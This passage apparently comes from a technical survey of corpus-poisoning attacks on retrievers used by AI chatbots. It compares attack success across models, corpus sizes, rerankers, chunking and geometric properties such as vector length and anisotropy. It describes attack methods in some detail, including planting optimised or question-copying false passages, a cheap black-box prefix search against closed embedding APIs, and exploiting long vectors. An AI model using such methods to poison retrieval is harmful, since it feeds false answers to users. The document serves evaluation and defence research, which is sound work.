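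The size of that gap is uncertain. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from *PoisonedRAG*'s NQ passages and changed nothing else, MiniLM still returned 93% of them in its top ten, but their corpus was reduced to about 24,000 passages. Korn used all 2.68 million NQ passages, with Contriever and one planted passage for each of 921 questions. A false passage written in the style of an encyclopedia reached the top ten for about 61.5% of the questions, and a different text that began with the question reached it for nearly all of them. The two texts asserted the same false answer in different words, so the copied question may not account for the whole gap.

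Korn's result suggests that an on-topic false passage without the question would be a better shared text. Its rate of 61.5% leaves room for other models to score higher or lower, which a rate of 100% doesn't. Such a passage is also closer to ordinary misinformation, whose authors rarely know how a reader will phrase a search. The missing experiment is to plant the same passages with and without the question in a full corpus and run several retrievers on both versions.

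### Fixed text compared with optimised text

A low success rate with fixed text is very weak evidence of safety. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tried both kinds of attack on the same retriever, a version of E5 they had trained. They took irrelevant MS MARCO passages and either inserted the query or changed tokens with a HotFlip-style search until the passage ranked first. They then retrained the retriever to resist particular attacks and repeated the measurements.

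| Training of the retriever | Query inserted: ranks first | Optimised edits: ranks first | Average search steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.3% | 100% | 16.2 |
| Against inserted text | 1.7% | 100% | 16.0 |
| Against HotFlip edits | 3.7% | 100% | 18.4 |
| Four methods combined | 1.3% | 100% | 24.2 |

On the standard retriever, attacks with inserted queries nearly always fail, while about 16 steps of search are enough to make an attack succeed every time. The difference would be smaller if the test counted the first ten results instead of only the first, or if the passages were on topic. But the second row would remain a problem under any counting rule, because training against inserted text cut the success of copied queries by more than half but did not slow the optimised attack. If developers chose models by their scores on a fixed set of passages, they could end up with models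 that resist little besides those passages.

Attacks can now be tailored to closed models without gradients, which nobody outside the company can compute. This weakens what used to be the best argument for fixed text. The attack by Chang and colleagues needs only the vectors that the interface returns. It samples thousands of ten-token prefixes, keeps the best fifth, and draws the next batch from the tokens that those prefixes have in common. With at most 150,000 calls per query, it cost about $0.21 per query on OpenAI's and Voyage AI's models and up to $0.76 on Alibaba's. A comparison with 100 known queries would therefore cost about $21 to $76 per model.

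Text fitted to each model is also clearly stronger. On the default model, GTE-ModernBERT, the malicious instruction alone never reached the top five in any of 11 datasets. A copied query helped, but less than an optimised prefix of the same length. On ArguAna the copy succeeded only about 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for optimised prefixes of around 15 tokens. (ArguAna's queries are far longer than the prefixes, which had at most 20 tokens, so the copy probably contained only the opening of each query.)

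However, like other known-query attacks, this one succeeds too often to rank the models. Fixed text is still useful as an easy first check, because if copied questions or plain false passages succeed on a model, an unskilled attacker can poison it. If they fail, the evaluator still has to try an attack fitted to the model.

### Rerankers and chunks

Many systems cut long documents into shorter pieces, called chunks, before embedding them. After the search, a second model, called a reranker, may read the query together with each result and reorder the retriever's results. Both steps can change what happens to a planted passage.

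Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, ran *PoisonedRAG* on NQ with and without chunking and a reranker. With only a retriever and GPT-4o, the system gave the attacker's answer to 88.2% of the questions. Adding both steps reduced the rate to 13.25%. With both steps, the rate was between 12% and 17% for all six language models they tried, on all three datasets.

Nie and colleagues added both steps at once, so the two figures don't show which one stopped the attack. A reranker alone seems unlikely to have stopped it. In Tamber and Lin's tests, four rerankers put 8.5% to 36.9% of random passages containing one copied question in their top five, while the five retrievers did so for 0% to 18.4%. The rerankers had an easier task because they sorted only 100 candidates, but they showed no sign of discounting copied questions. On SciFact, the reranker MonoT5-large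 put every such passage in its top five, while BGE-large did so for 42%.

Chunking could matter more if it separates the copied question from the false answer. The chunk with the question would then rank high but contain nothing harmful, and the chunk with the answer would lose the text that helped it rank high. Nie and colleagues used chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters. By Kumar and Sahaym's count, *PoisonedRAG*'s NQ passages have a median of 36 words, or roughly 200 characters. Chunks of 128 characters would cut most of these passages in two and chunks of 512 would leave them whole, so a result from one chunk size may not hold for another.

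The chatbot is another source of variation. Korn kept the retriever and the language model the same and changed only how the system used the retrieved text. In all four designs, the system retrieved the attack passage for nearly every question. But among questions the system answered correctly on a clean corpus, the attack succeeded on 82% with the simplest design and 24% with one that lets the model use code to search thousands of related passages. Comparing retrievers by the chatbot's final answers would mix differences like these with differences between the embedding models.

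A test of the retriever alone is still right for choosing an embedding model, or for a search engine whose users see the ranked list. It should embed the same chunks as the real system, and *k* should match the number of results the retriever passes on. If a reranker receives 100 candidates, a planted passage in 60th place reaches it. MiniLM's results in the broad test showed that planted passages can get that far much more often than they reach the first 10.

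A reranker can only sort the passages it receives, so the retriever's rate at that depth limits how often a planted passage can reach the later stages. A low rate protects the whole system against that attack, whatever the reranker does. If the rate is high, only a test of the complete system can show how many planted passages get through.

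## What a poisoning budget means when corpus size changes

Testers state the size of an attack either as a count, such as 50 planted passages, or as a *poisoning rate*, the count divided by the number of passages in the corpus. The choice doesn't matter when every retriever searches the same corpus, because 50 passages are the same share for each. But the corpora in these tests differ in size by a factor of a thousand, so two budgets with the same count can have very different rates, and vice versa.

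| Corpus | Passages | 50 passages as a share | Passages in 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 0.58% | 1 |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 0.087% | 6 |
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 0.0019% | 268 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.00096% | 523 |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.00057% | 884 |

At 0.01%, the attacker gets one passage on ArguAna and 884 on MS MARCO.

### The case for each unit

A share of the corpus reflects how much an attacker could plausibly contribute. Someone with a few accounts might write a small fraction of the posts on a busy forum but most of the posts on a tiny one. The share also determines how likely people are to come across the planted text. A moderator who reads 1,000 passages at random would expect to find about six of 50 planted ones in ArguAna, but would have only about a 0.6% chance of finding even one in MS MARCO.

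A budget stated as a number of passages reflects how much computation the attack needs. Each optimised passage requires its own search, and Li and colleagues found in their 2025 replication that the time per search depends on the size of the retriever, not on the dataset. At their 15 minutes per passage on one GPU, planting passages equal to 0.5% of the corpus takes about 11 hours for ArguAna and would take about 15 months for MS MARCO (20 years with the original code).

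The number of poisoned passages also determines how finely the attacker can divide the target queries, regardless of corpus size. In the broad test by Ben-Tov and Sharif, 100 passages split about 25,000 sample queries into groups of 250 on average, while ten passages would leave groups of 2,500.

Cost limits an attacker less when the poisoned text needs no search, as with a copied question or a false article from a language model. An attacker can produce thousands of these cheaply, so the limit is how many they can get into the collection. A share of the corpus may then describe the attacker's budget better than a fixed number of texts.

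Neither unit measures how hard the attack is, though, because a planted passage only has to outscore the *k*-th genuine passage to reach the top *k*. Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude from their broad test that an attacker mostly needs to plant at least 0.001% of the corpus to reach the top ten for more than 10% of queries. Their evidence comes from planting 100 passages in MS MARCO, so it supports a minimum of about 100 passages equally well. On ArguAna, 0.001% would be less than a tenth of one passage.

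### Fifty passages moved between datasets

Zhong and colleagues tested their Contriever passages on other datasets, keeping the number of passages fixed while their share of the corpus varied a thousandfold. They used one set of 50 passages built from NQ's training questions and another 50 built from MS MARCO's. The table gives the attack success rate at 20 for each set, including the result on its own dataset for comparison.

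| Corpus | 50 passages as a share | Built from NQ questions | Built from MS MARCO questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 0.58% | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| SCIDOCS | 0.19% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| FiQA | 0.087% | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| TREC-COVID | 0.029% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Quora | 0.0096% | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| NQ | 0.0019% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| HotpotQA | 0.00096% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FEVER | 0.00092% | 97.9% | 86.4% |
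| MS MARCO | 0.00057% | 95.3% | 98.6% |

Success rates mostly rise down the table even though the passages' share of the corpus falls, so the share does not decide success. Both sets of passages did worst on ArguAna, where they made up the largest share of the corpus. The NQ set succeeded on 95.3% of queries on MS MARCO, where its share was a thousand times smaller than on ArguAna.

The queries changed along with the corpus, so this doesn't mean that a large corpus helps the attacker. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments, and the task in SCIDOCS is to find the papers that a scientific article cites. HotpotQA's queries, like NQ's, are questions answered from Wikipedia. The similarity between the test queries and the attacker's sample seems to explain the order better than corpus size does. The experiment also covers only Contriever, and the attack succeeds so easily on it that a moderate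 effect of corpus size would be hard to see.

In a follow-up, Zhong and colleagues tested how much planting 50 passages adds over planting one. For each test query, they found the most similar NQ training question and planted only the passage that worked best on that question. No attacker could swap passages for each query this way. On HotpotQA, the other 49 passages add less than three points, since the single passage already succeeds on 97.3% of queries. On ArguAna, the single passage succeeds on 23.5%, and the full set triples that. When the test queries are unlike the NQ training questions, the attacker can't predict which passage will match a query, so each additional passage gives another chance of a match.

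Li and colleagues instead fixed the number of planted passages as a share of the corpus. They tested shares of 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.5% on ArguAna and FiQA, which they chose because small corpora keep the number of planted passages manageable. These shares range from 1 to about 43 passages on ArguAna and from about 6 to 288 on FiQA. The simulated attacker had no sample queries and targeted groups of passages already in the corpus.

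With a budget of 0.01% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on more than 80% of queries on both datasets for Contriever and Contriever-ms. It had little effect on the two DPR models and Dragon+ at any of the four budgets. On ArguAna, 0.01% is a single passage. That passage, built from ArguAna's own text, did better against Contriever than the 50 that Zhong and colleagues had transferred from NQ. Both tests counted the first 20 results. ArguAna's queries are arguments, much like the passages in its corpus, so a passage built to match the corpus probably also matched the queries well.

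### Changing only the size of the corpus

Isolating the effect of corpus size requires keeping the queries and planted passages the same while changing the number of genuine passages. *SilentRetrieval* comes close in one experiment, which uses Contriever, plants one document for each of 3,452 NQ questions, and enlarges the corpus in steps from 100,000 passages to 21 million.

| Genuine passages | Planted share | Planted document in top 10 | Chatbot gives the planted answer |
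|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.45% | 86.4% | 59.8% |
| 361,000 | 0.96% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 500,000 | 0.69% | 83.6% | 56.2% |
| 1 million | 0.35% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 million | 0.069% | 79.3% | 49.1% |
| 10 million | 0.035% | 77.8% | 46.2% |
| 21 million | 0.016% | 74.2% | 41.5% |

The share fell by a factor of about 210, but success in the top ten fell by only 12 points, or roughly five points for each tenfold increase in corpus size. The last three rows use a sample of 1,500 questions, with a margin of error of 2 to 2.5 points, so the exact differences between them mean little. The chatbot's answers changed more, by 18 points. A larger corpus probably gives the chatbot better genuine passages to read alongside the planted one.

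The shares in the table include all 3,452 planted documents, although only one of them targets any given question. That one document makes up 0.001% of the smallest corpus and about 0.000005% of the largest.

Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, where they attacked a system that designs proteins from written requests. The system first searches a corpus of 712,248 records and retrieves the 16 whose descriptions are closest to the request. When Koilakos and colleagues shrank the corpus by removing genuine records at random, the planted records reached the top 16 steadily more often.

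### The score a planted passage has to beat

A simple model explains why size can act so slowly. For one query, treat the scores of the *N* genuine passages as independent draws from a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations above the average. The chance that a single passage scores above *t* is then very roughly e^(−*t*²/2), so about *N* · e^(−*t*²/2) passages do. The best score lies near the point where that number drops to one:

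*N* · e^(−*t*²/2) = 1, which gives *t* = √(2 ln *N*).

The logarithm flattens the growth and the square root flattens it again. For the *k*-th best score, the same steps give √(2 ln(*N*/*k*)).

| Corpus | Best genuine score | Tenth-best genuine score |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| FiQA | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| NQ | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| MS MARCO | 5.7 | 5.2 |

(The rough tail formula puts the best scores about 0.4 too high, but it does so for every corpus, so the differences between corpora are still about right.)

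MS MARCO is 153 times as large as FiQA, but the score a planted passage needs to reach the top ten is only about one standard deviation higher. Corpus size therefore changes the outcome only for passages that score between about 4.2 and 5.2. For example, a passage that scores 7 reaches the top ten in both corpora, while one that scores 3 reaches it in neither. In *SilentRetrieval*'s test, the threshold would also rise by about one standard deviation from the smallest corpus to the largest, and about 12% of the planted documents apparently scored within that one-standard-deviation range.

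Part of this holds without assuming a normal distribution. If an evaluator deletes a random 90% of the genuine passages, about 90% of those ranked above a planted passage disappear, so a planted passage in 100th place moves up to about 10th. Success at 10 in the reduced corpus should therefore be close to success at 100 in the full one. Anyone who has measured success at several values of *k* can estimate the effect of corpus size without a new experiment.

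The estimated effect is large for models that are hard to attack. On a random tenth of MS MARCO, GASLITE's success rate at 10 in the broad test would have risen from 3.4% to around 27% on GTR-T5 and from 0.9% to nearly 8% on MiniLM, but only from 54% to 79% on Contriever-ms. Although the threshold grows slowly with corpus size, a smaller corpus can multiply a low success rate several times, because many of the planted passages can be just short of the top ten.

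The concept test would work even worse on a smaller corpus. With ten passages, it already fails to separate the models at *k* = 100, so on a tenth of MS MARCO it would also fail at *k* = 10. Concept queries separate the nine retrievers partly because MS MARCO is large.

### Where the model breaks down

Real scores are neither independent nor normally distributed. A query about Harry Potter has a small group of passages that match it well and millions that are unrelated. Adding a million passages about plumbing would hardly change its top ten, but adding a thousand about Potter might fill it. The number of close rivals for the target queries is what matters, and total corpus size is only a rough guide to that number.

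*SilentRetrieval* reports that planted documents reached the top five results for 76.8% of questions in a corpus of 361,000 passages. Doubling the corpus with similar passages should push a document from fifth place to about tenth, so the share of questions with a planted document in the top ten should have fallen to about 77%. It was still 81.4% at a million passages, so the added passages evidently competed less strongly than the original ones. The 361,000 include about 109,000 passages that answer questions or nearly do, while the larger corpora add general samples of Wikipedia. The table therefore probably understates how much protection a larger corpus would give if the number of close competitors grew too.

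The effect of near-duplicates on an attack depends on which passage they copy. A hundred copies of an irrelevant passage add to the corpus size without making the attack any harder, but a hundred near-copies of a good match can make it harder by filling the top ten with scores almost as high as the best one.

The protein study measured the second effect. Koilakos and colleagues wrote each of 100 requests twice, once in the rigid template used by the corpus descriptions and once in ordinary language. With the template, the 16th-closest genuine record had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the request, and a planted record that closely restated the request ranked in the first 16 for 58% of requests. With ordinary language, the similarity fell to 0.83 and the planted record ranked in the first 16 for 97%. With 1,500 general-purpose planted records, about 0.2% of the corpus, the rates were 14% for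 the template and 60% for ordinary language. The corpus, the count and the share were the same for both phrasings, and the main difference was how many genuine records resembled the request.

### Ten passages against an established brand

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested how well a small poisoning budget works against many competing passages on the same subject. They tried to promote an invented phone brand, iGASLITE, to people shopping for a phone. A language model wrote 150 shopping questions, such as which phone has the best battery. The corpus was MS MARCO plus 200 passages that promoted competing brands, and the retriever was E5. The attacker used about half of the questions to build ten passages.

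On the remaining questions, Ben-Tov and Sharif counted how often each brand's keywords appeared in the first ten results. The figures for real brands are from before the attack.

| Brand | Passages with its keywords | Share of corpus | Visible in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 114,900 | 1.3% | 77.5% |
| Pixel | 37,400 | 0.42% | 68.8% |
| Galaxy | 13,700 | 0.15% | 82.5% |
| Xiaomi | 212 | 0.0024% | 7.5% |
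| OnePlus | 77 | 0.00087% | 16.2% |
| iGASLITE, plain advertisement | 10 | 0.00011% | 0.0% |
| iGASLITE, optimised | 10 | 0.00011% | 76.2% |

Ten optimised passages made an unknown brand about as visible as the iPhone, whose keywords appear in more than ten thousand times as many passages. The visibility percentages are consistent with a test set of 80 questions. If that is its size, the two brands' results differ by one question.

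Ben-Tov and Sharif reasonably present the result as evidence that the attack is efficient, but comparing shares exaggerates the imbalance. The iPhone's keywords include "Apple", so its 1.3% share (114,900 passages) includes passages about fruit and the company's other products. Few of these would be good answers for someone choosing a phone. The 200 promotional passages compete more directly with the ten planted ones, which equal a twentieth of their number.

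Even among the real brands, share is a poor guide to visibility. Galaxy appears in an eighth as many passages as the iPhone but is slightly more visible. OnePlus appears in about a third as many as Xiaomi but is twice as visible. The two iGASLITE rows show the problem most clearly. Their budgets are identical in both units, but visibility is 0% in one row and 76.2% in the other, so a poisoning rate is almost uninformative without a description of the text.

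### When testers shrink the corpus

Embedding a whole corpus with every retriever in a comparison takes a lot of compute when the models have billions of parameters, so many testers use only a small part of the corpus. The smaller corpus favours the attacker and can change which model looks safer.

Corpus size may have reversed the ranking of ANCE and Contriever-ms. With one planted passage, ANCE was much safer than Contriever-ms on the full NQ corpus in the 2025 repetition, but slightly more vulnerable on the 10,000 NQ passages that Su and colleagues used. Their attack used shorter passages and a shorter search, which should have made it weaker, so the smaller corpus is the most likely reason for the reversal.

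Counting fewer top results can correct for a moderate reduction in corpus size. In a random tenth of a corpus, success at 1 roughly approximates success at 10 in the whole. But Su and colleagues kept only one NQ passage in 268, so even first place in their corpus corresponds to somewhere in the first few hundred places in full NQ. Once a random cut is larger than *k*-fold, no cutoff in the reduced corpus can approximate the top *k* of the full one.

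Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) cut the corpus much further in *ToxicRAG*. For each of 100 questions, their attack plants one false document written as a news update that overturns the accepted answer. For the main tests, they indexed only the genuine passages that the dataset links to those questions. On NQ, that left 115 to 127 genuine passages out of 2.7 million, so the 100 planted documents made up almost half of the index.

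Lu and colleagues count a hit when any planted document is in the first five results, even one written for a different question. A random ranking of this index would still score about 95%. The table compares their results for four retrievers with the rates a random ranking would produce.

| Retriever | NQ, 115–127 genuine passages | HotpotQA, 200 | MS MARCO, 9,139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 100% | 100% | 66% |
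| BGE-base | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| BGE-large | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| E5 | 100% | 100% | 63% |
| Random ranking | about 95% | about 87% | about 5% |

The NQ and HotpotQA columns don't help determine which retriever is safer. On NQ, all five attacks that Lu and colleagues compared also scored 100%. Planted documents filled 45% to 47% of the top five results, almost exactly their share of the index. Each question had only one or two relevant genuine passages, so the search had to fill the remaining places with unrelated text, and nearly half of the available text was planted.

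The MS MARCO column is more informative, since random ranking would score only about 5% there and the four retrievers' scores differ by up to 16 points. Its index has about 91 genuine passages per question, so each planted document probably competed with more genuine passages on the same subject. The index is still only a thousandth of the full corpus.

Lu and colleagues warn that these results don't represent searches of the full corpora. In a separate test on HotpotQA, they used 1,000 to 100,000 genuine documents, filling up the index with random documents, and found that their attack's success varied less with corpus size than a rival attack's. That test measured the chatbot's answers with one retriever, so it can't show how corpus size affects a comparison of retrievers. Its largest corpus was about a fiftieth the size of full HotpotQA.

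Defences that re-sort the results have a similar problem, because they work on a pool of candidates. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) lowers the scores of passages whose match with the query is unstable under small random changes. It centres the correction on a cut-off score whose rank depends on the square root of the pool size. This would be the 10th-highest score in a pool of 100 and about the 2,974th in all of MS MARCO. The paper reports that the defence reduces the share of queries with a planted passage in the first 50 to around 30% on NQ and MS MARCO. How impressive that is depends on the pool size, because the first 50 places are half of a pool of 100 but about 1/54,000 of the full NQ corpus.

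### What to report with a budget

A report should give both the number of poisoned passages and the corpus size, because a reader can calculate the share from them but can't recover either number from the share alone. If the attack targets known questions, the report should also give the number of passages aimed at each question. Five passages aimed at each of 100 questions is a very different attack from 500 passages aimed at all questions, even though both are the same share of the corpus.

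*k* is best reported with the corpus size, since halving the corpus at random has about the same effect as doubling *k*. Once the search has ranked the passages, reporting success at *k* = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 takes almost no extra work and lets readers estimate success in a smaller corpus. Estimates for a larger corpus depend on what the added passages are about.

If the testers reduced the corpus, readers also need to know how they chose the passages to keep. A random sample loses most of the passages that compete closely with the poisoned ones, while a sample built around the test questions keeps some of them and drops the rest of the collection. In either case, it helps to report the success rate of a random ranking as a control, which would have exposed the problem with the NQ index in *ToxicRAG*. Another useful control is the success rate of the same number of unoptimised passages,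 which was 0% for the ordinary iGASLITE advertisement.

These figures don't make results from two datasets comparable. Fifty poisoned passages in ArguAna and 50 in MS MARCO compete with different passages for different queries, even if both counts are converted to percentages. To find out which of two retrievers is harder to poison, an evaluator has to test both on the same corpus with the same queries, preferably a corpus similar in size and subject to the one the retriever will search.

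## Which model properties go with attack success

Vector length has the best support among the properties that might explain why some retrievers are easier to poison than others. It accounts for much of Contriever's weakness, but not for the differences among other dot-product models. Retrievers whose vectors point in a narrow range of directions may also be easier to attack, but the evidence comes from a handful of models. In one model family, larger versions were mostly harder to poison. None of the comparisons changed just one property of a retriever, rebuilt the attack for the changed model and measured success again, so it is still hard to tell which properties affect attack success and which only correlate with it.

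### Dot product or cosine

Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product retrievers are more vulnerable than cosine retrievers. The average success rates in their main comparison seem to agree:

| Test | Four dot-product models | Five cosine models | ANCE and mMPNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, 1 passage | 63% | 26% | 27% |
| Concept, 10 passages | 79% | 52% | 58% |
| Broad, 100 passages | 42% | 7% | 9% |

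Apart from Contriever and Contriever-ms, the dot-product models (ANCE and mMPNet) have average attack success close to that of the cosine models. Contriever-ms is Contriever with extra training, so the difference between dot-product and cosine models comes largely from one network. With concept queries, two cosine models, Arctic and E5, are easier to attack than either ANCE or mMPNet.

The models aMPNet and mMPNet are the closest to a matched pair, since they share a pretrained network. With ten passages per concept, GASLITE succeeded about twice as often on mMPNet, the dot-product model, as on aMPNet. This is consistent with dot-product models being easier to attack. But the two models also differ in their later training and in how they build a passage's vector, since aMPNet averages the vectors of all the tokens while mMPNet uses the vector of a special first token. Any of these differences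 could explain the gap.

### What happens when length stops counting

The case for length is stronger on Contriever itself, where the attack makes heavy use of long vectors.

One of the known queries in the GASLITE tests asks for the name of Hopalong Cassidy's horse. On Contriever-ms, the query's dot product with itself is 2.36, so its vector has a length of √2.36, or about 1.54. The query's dot product is 1.97 with the best real passage and 4.29 with GASLITE's passage. Even if GASLITE's passage vector points in exactly the same direction as the query's, it must have a length of at least 4.29 / 1.54 = 2.8 to reach that score, nearly twice the length of the query's.

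Zhong and colleagues tested Contriever without this weakness by shortening every passage vector above a set length to that length. They then searched NQ with their 50 adversarial passages in the corpus. Retrieval accuracy here means top-20 accuracy without an attack.

| Limit on vector length | Attack success at 20 | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
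| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Near zero (same as cosine) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

(The clipping formula printed in the paper has its fraction upside down and would make long vectors longer. To clip a vector, multiply it by the smaller of its length and the limit, then divide by its length.)

Removing all differences in embedding length cut attack success to zero but lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. A length limit of 1.75 gave almost the same protection and lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. Contriever learned to use length, so it does worse when the search ignores it. A model trained for cosine similarity can avoid this loss. For example, E5 scores slightly higher than Contriever-ms on ordinary MS MARCO search.

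The zero shows that these particular passages depended on the length of their vectors. It doesn't show that a clipped Contriever is safe, because the original search favored long vectors, and Zhong and colleagues don't describe building new passages for the clipped model. An attacker who knew about the limit would look for better directions instead.

Two results from Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest different answers about how well a rebuilt attack might work. In the first, they penalised long vectors during GASLITE's search on Contriever-ms and discarded any passage whose vector was longer than the longest real one. With ten passages per concept, success fell from 99.9% to 9.6%, lower than for any of the cosine models. They expect better tuning to raise the success rate.

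The centroid reference uses simulated vectors that are longer than 99% of real passage vectors but still within the range of real lengths. In the broad test, 100 of them succeeded on 96% of queries for Contriever and 62% for Contriever-ms. So an attack doesn't need extreme length if its vectors point in the right directions. Length seems to compensate for the difficulty of finding text whose vectors do. Strict clipping would remove the simulated vectors' length advantage too.

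### Why the dot product hurts some models more

All the retrievers in the 2025 replication by Li and colleagues use the dot product, so the similarity function can't explain the large differences in attack success between them. With 50 passages on NQ, the study's faster version of the attack succeeded on between 12.0% of questions (DPR-nq) and 99.4% (Contriever).

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the lengths of the vectors. They measured adversarial passages built from ArguAna's corpus without using any queries. On Contriever, the vectors of these passages averaged 8.51 in length, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. On Dragon+, which the attack barely affected, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. The extra length alone therefore multiplied an adversarial passage's score by about five on Contriever but only by 1.08 on Dragon+.

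Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that GASLITE was more successful on models where its adversarial passages had longer vectors. But the length of a finished passage's vector depends on both the model and how well the search went, and a search that gets stuck early may leave the vector short. The figures for Dragon+ therefore don't rule out the possibility that some text would have a very long vector in that model.

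Ben-Tov and Sharif don't explain why Contriever can produce such long vectors and mMPNet can't. One likely reason is *pooling*, the step that combines the token vectors into one vector for the whole passage. BERT-style networks end with a normalisation step that keeps the token vectors at roughly similar lengths. ANCE, mMPNet, Dragon+ and the DPR models use only the vector of the special first token, so the text has little effect on the passage vector's length.

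Contriever averages all the token vectors, and the length of the average depends on how closely their directions match. Fifty vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other have an average of length 1/√50, or about 0.14. If all fifty point the same way, the average has length 1. An attacker who chooses tokens whose vectors point in similar directions could in principle make the average seven times longer, so this could account for the fivefold increase on Contriever.

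The average dot products in the known-query test are consistent with this:

| Retriever | Pooling | Unrelated statement | Statement plus copied query | Statement plus GASLITE's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | average | 0.46 | 1.41 | 3.45 |
| Contriever-ms | average | 0.49 | 1.62 | 3.65 |
| mMPNet | first token | 5.9 | 27.1 | 41.2 |
| ANCE | first token | 698.4 | 710.1 | 719.2 |

GASLITE's passages score about 2.5 times as high as a copied query on Contriever, 1.5 times as high on mMPNet and 1% higher on ANCE, which applies a further normalisation step after pooling. These gains come partly from better embedding directions, so they don't measure embedding length alone. Both dot-product retrievers that average their tokens are versions of Contriever, so something else about that network could be responsible. Nobody in these studies trained the same network once with each kind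 of pooling and attacked both versions.

### Why a crowded space could help an attacker

Length can't explain the differences among cosine models. For those, Ben-Tov and Sharif point to *anisotropy*, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions. If a model spread its vectors evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random texts would typically be within about 1/√768, or 0.04, of zero. On E5, unrelated texts have a similarity of about 0.7.

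Crowding raises the scores of real passages as well as planted ones, but a planted passage can still outscore a typical random passage by a wide margin if it is placed at the centroid of the embeddings. For a large set of unit vectors, the average similarity to the centroid is the square root of the average similarity between pairs. If random pairs average 0.7, a passage at the centroid averages √0.7, or about 0.84.

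Of course, it has to outrank good matches, not random passages. Suppose that queries and passages crowd around the same direction, and call the similarity of random pairs *a*. A real passage covers some share *s* of the distance from *a* to a perfect score of 1, so it scores *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*. A planted passage at the centre scores √*a*, and it wins whenever

*s* < √*a* / (1 + √*a*).

| Similarity of random pairs | Score of a passage at the centre | Share a real passage must cover to beat it |
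|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 35% |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 46% |

In the most crowded of these spaces, the planted passage outranks every real one that covers less than 46% of the distance. Good matches often cover more. For the question about Hopalong Cassidy's horse, the best real passage has a similarity of 0.905 on E5, which is 68% of the way from 0.7 to 1, so it would outrank a single planted passage at the centre. With more passages, the attacker can aim each one at a group of similar queries, which are more crowded than queries overall.

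Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the effect a little differently, suggesting that an attacker needs more passages when a model's queries spread over a wider region. They also connect the effect to *hubness*, the tendency of some vectors to be near neighbours of very many others. Such vectors are likely to lie at the centre of a crowded space.

To predict vulnerability from hubness, an evaluator would have to measure hubness among real passages before the attack. A common measure of a passage's hubness is the number of queries that have it among their *k* nearest neighbours. For a single planted passage, that number divided by the total number of queries is the attack success rate at *k*, so calling a successful adversarial passage a hub only restates its success. Ben-Tov and Sharif instead infer a model's exposure to hubs from its anisotropy and the attack results.

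### Anisotropy among the cosine models

The main example is E5, whose embeddings are much more crowded than MiniLM's and which is consistently easier to attack. The centroid vectors support a geometric explanation, because using them requires no search for text and they still worked far better as attacks on E5 than on MiniLM. But the two models also differ in size, number of layers and number of dimensions, and comparing one pair can't show which difference matters.

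The known-query test allows a rough check on all five cosine models because it includes the similarity between each query and an unrelated toxic statement.

| Retriever | Similarity of query and unrelated statement | Concept success, 1 passage | Broad success, 100 centroid vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 12.4% | 1.3% |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 51.4% | 81.1% |
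| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 17.0% | 11.5% |
| E5 | 0.69 | 42.6% | 47.1% |

The two models with similarities near zero are the hardest to attack, as the hypothesis predicts. But Arctic has the highest success rate despite a lower similarity than GTR-T5 or E5. Across all five models, the correlation between this similarity and success with one concept passage is only about 0.5, which is far too weak to mean much with so few models.

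However, this similarity may be a poor measure for Arctic. Arctic's developers recommend putting an instruction before queries but not passages. The instruction could move all the queries away from the passages while leaving the queries close to each other, and that closeness lets one passage match many queries. The high success of the centroid vectors on Arctic suggests that its queries are close together. A better test of the hypothesis would measure anisotropy on the target queries.

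### What a correlation of 0.91 is worth with seven models

Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven cosine retrievers, leaving out Contriever-ms because the length of its vectors would have distorted the result. For each model and dataset, they averaged the cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of passages and compared this average with the attack success rate. On MS MARCO, the linear correlation between the two was 0.91.

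That is a strong correlation, but seven points leave a lot of room for luck. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* into

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

For *r* = 0.91, *z* is 1.53. Its standard error is 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models, so with seven models it is 0.5. The 95% interval for *z* is about 0.55 to 2.51, which converts back to a correlation between 0.50 and 0.99. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in success associated with anisotropy, which could be anywhere from 25% to 97%.

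The interval also assumes that the data are roughly normally distributed, and they are not. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, the success rates were 10.1% for ReasonEmbed, 8.4% for DIVER and 6.1% for BGE-M3, while the other four models were below 1%. The correlation therefore reflects little more than the fact that ReasonEmbed, DIVER and BGE-M3 have more crowded vectors, on average, than the rest. Three models picked at random from the seven would be exactly those three with probability 1 in 35.

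Li and colleagues examined 36 correlations, using two measures of geometry, six kinds of robustness and three datasets. With that many, one or two strong correlations can easily arise by chance. But only six concern poisoning, and the 0.91 correlation would remain statistically significant after a correction for six tests, though not after a correction for 36.

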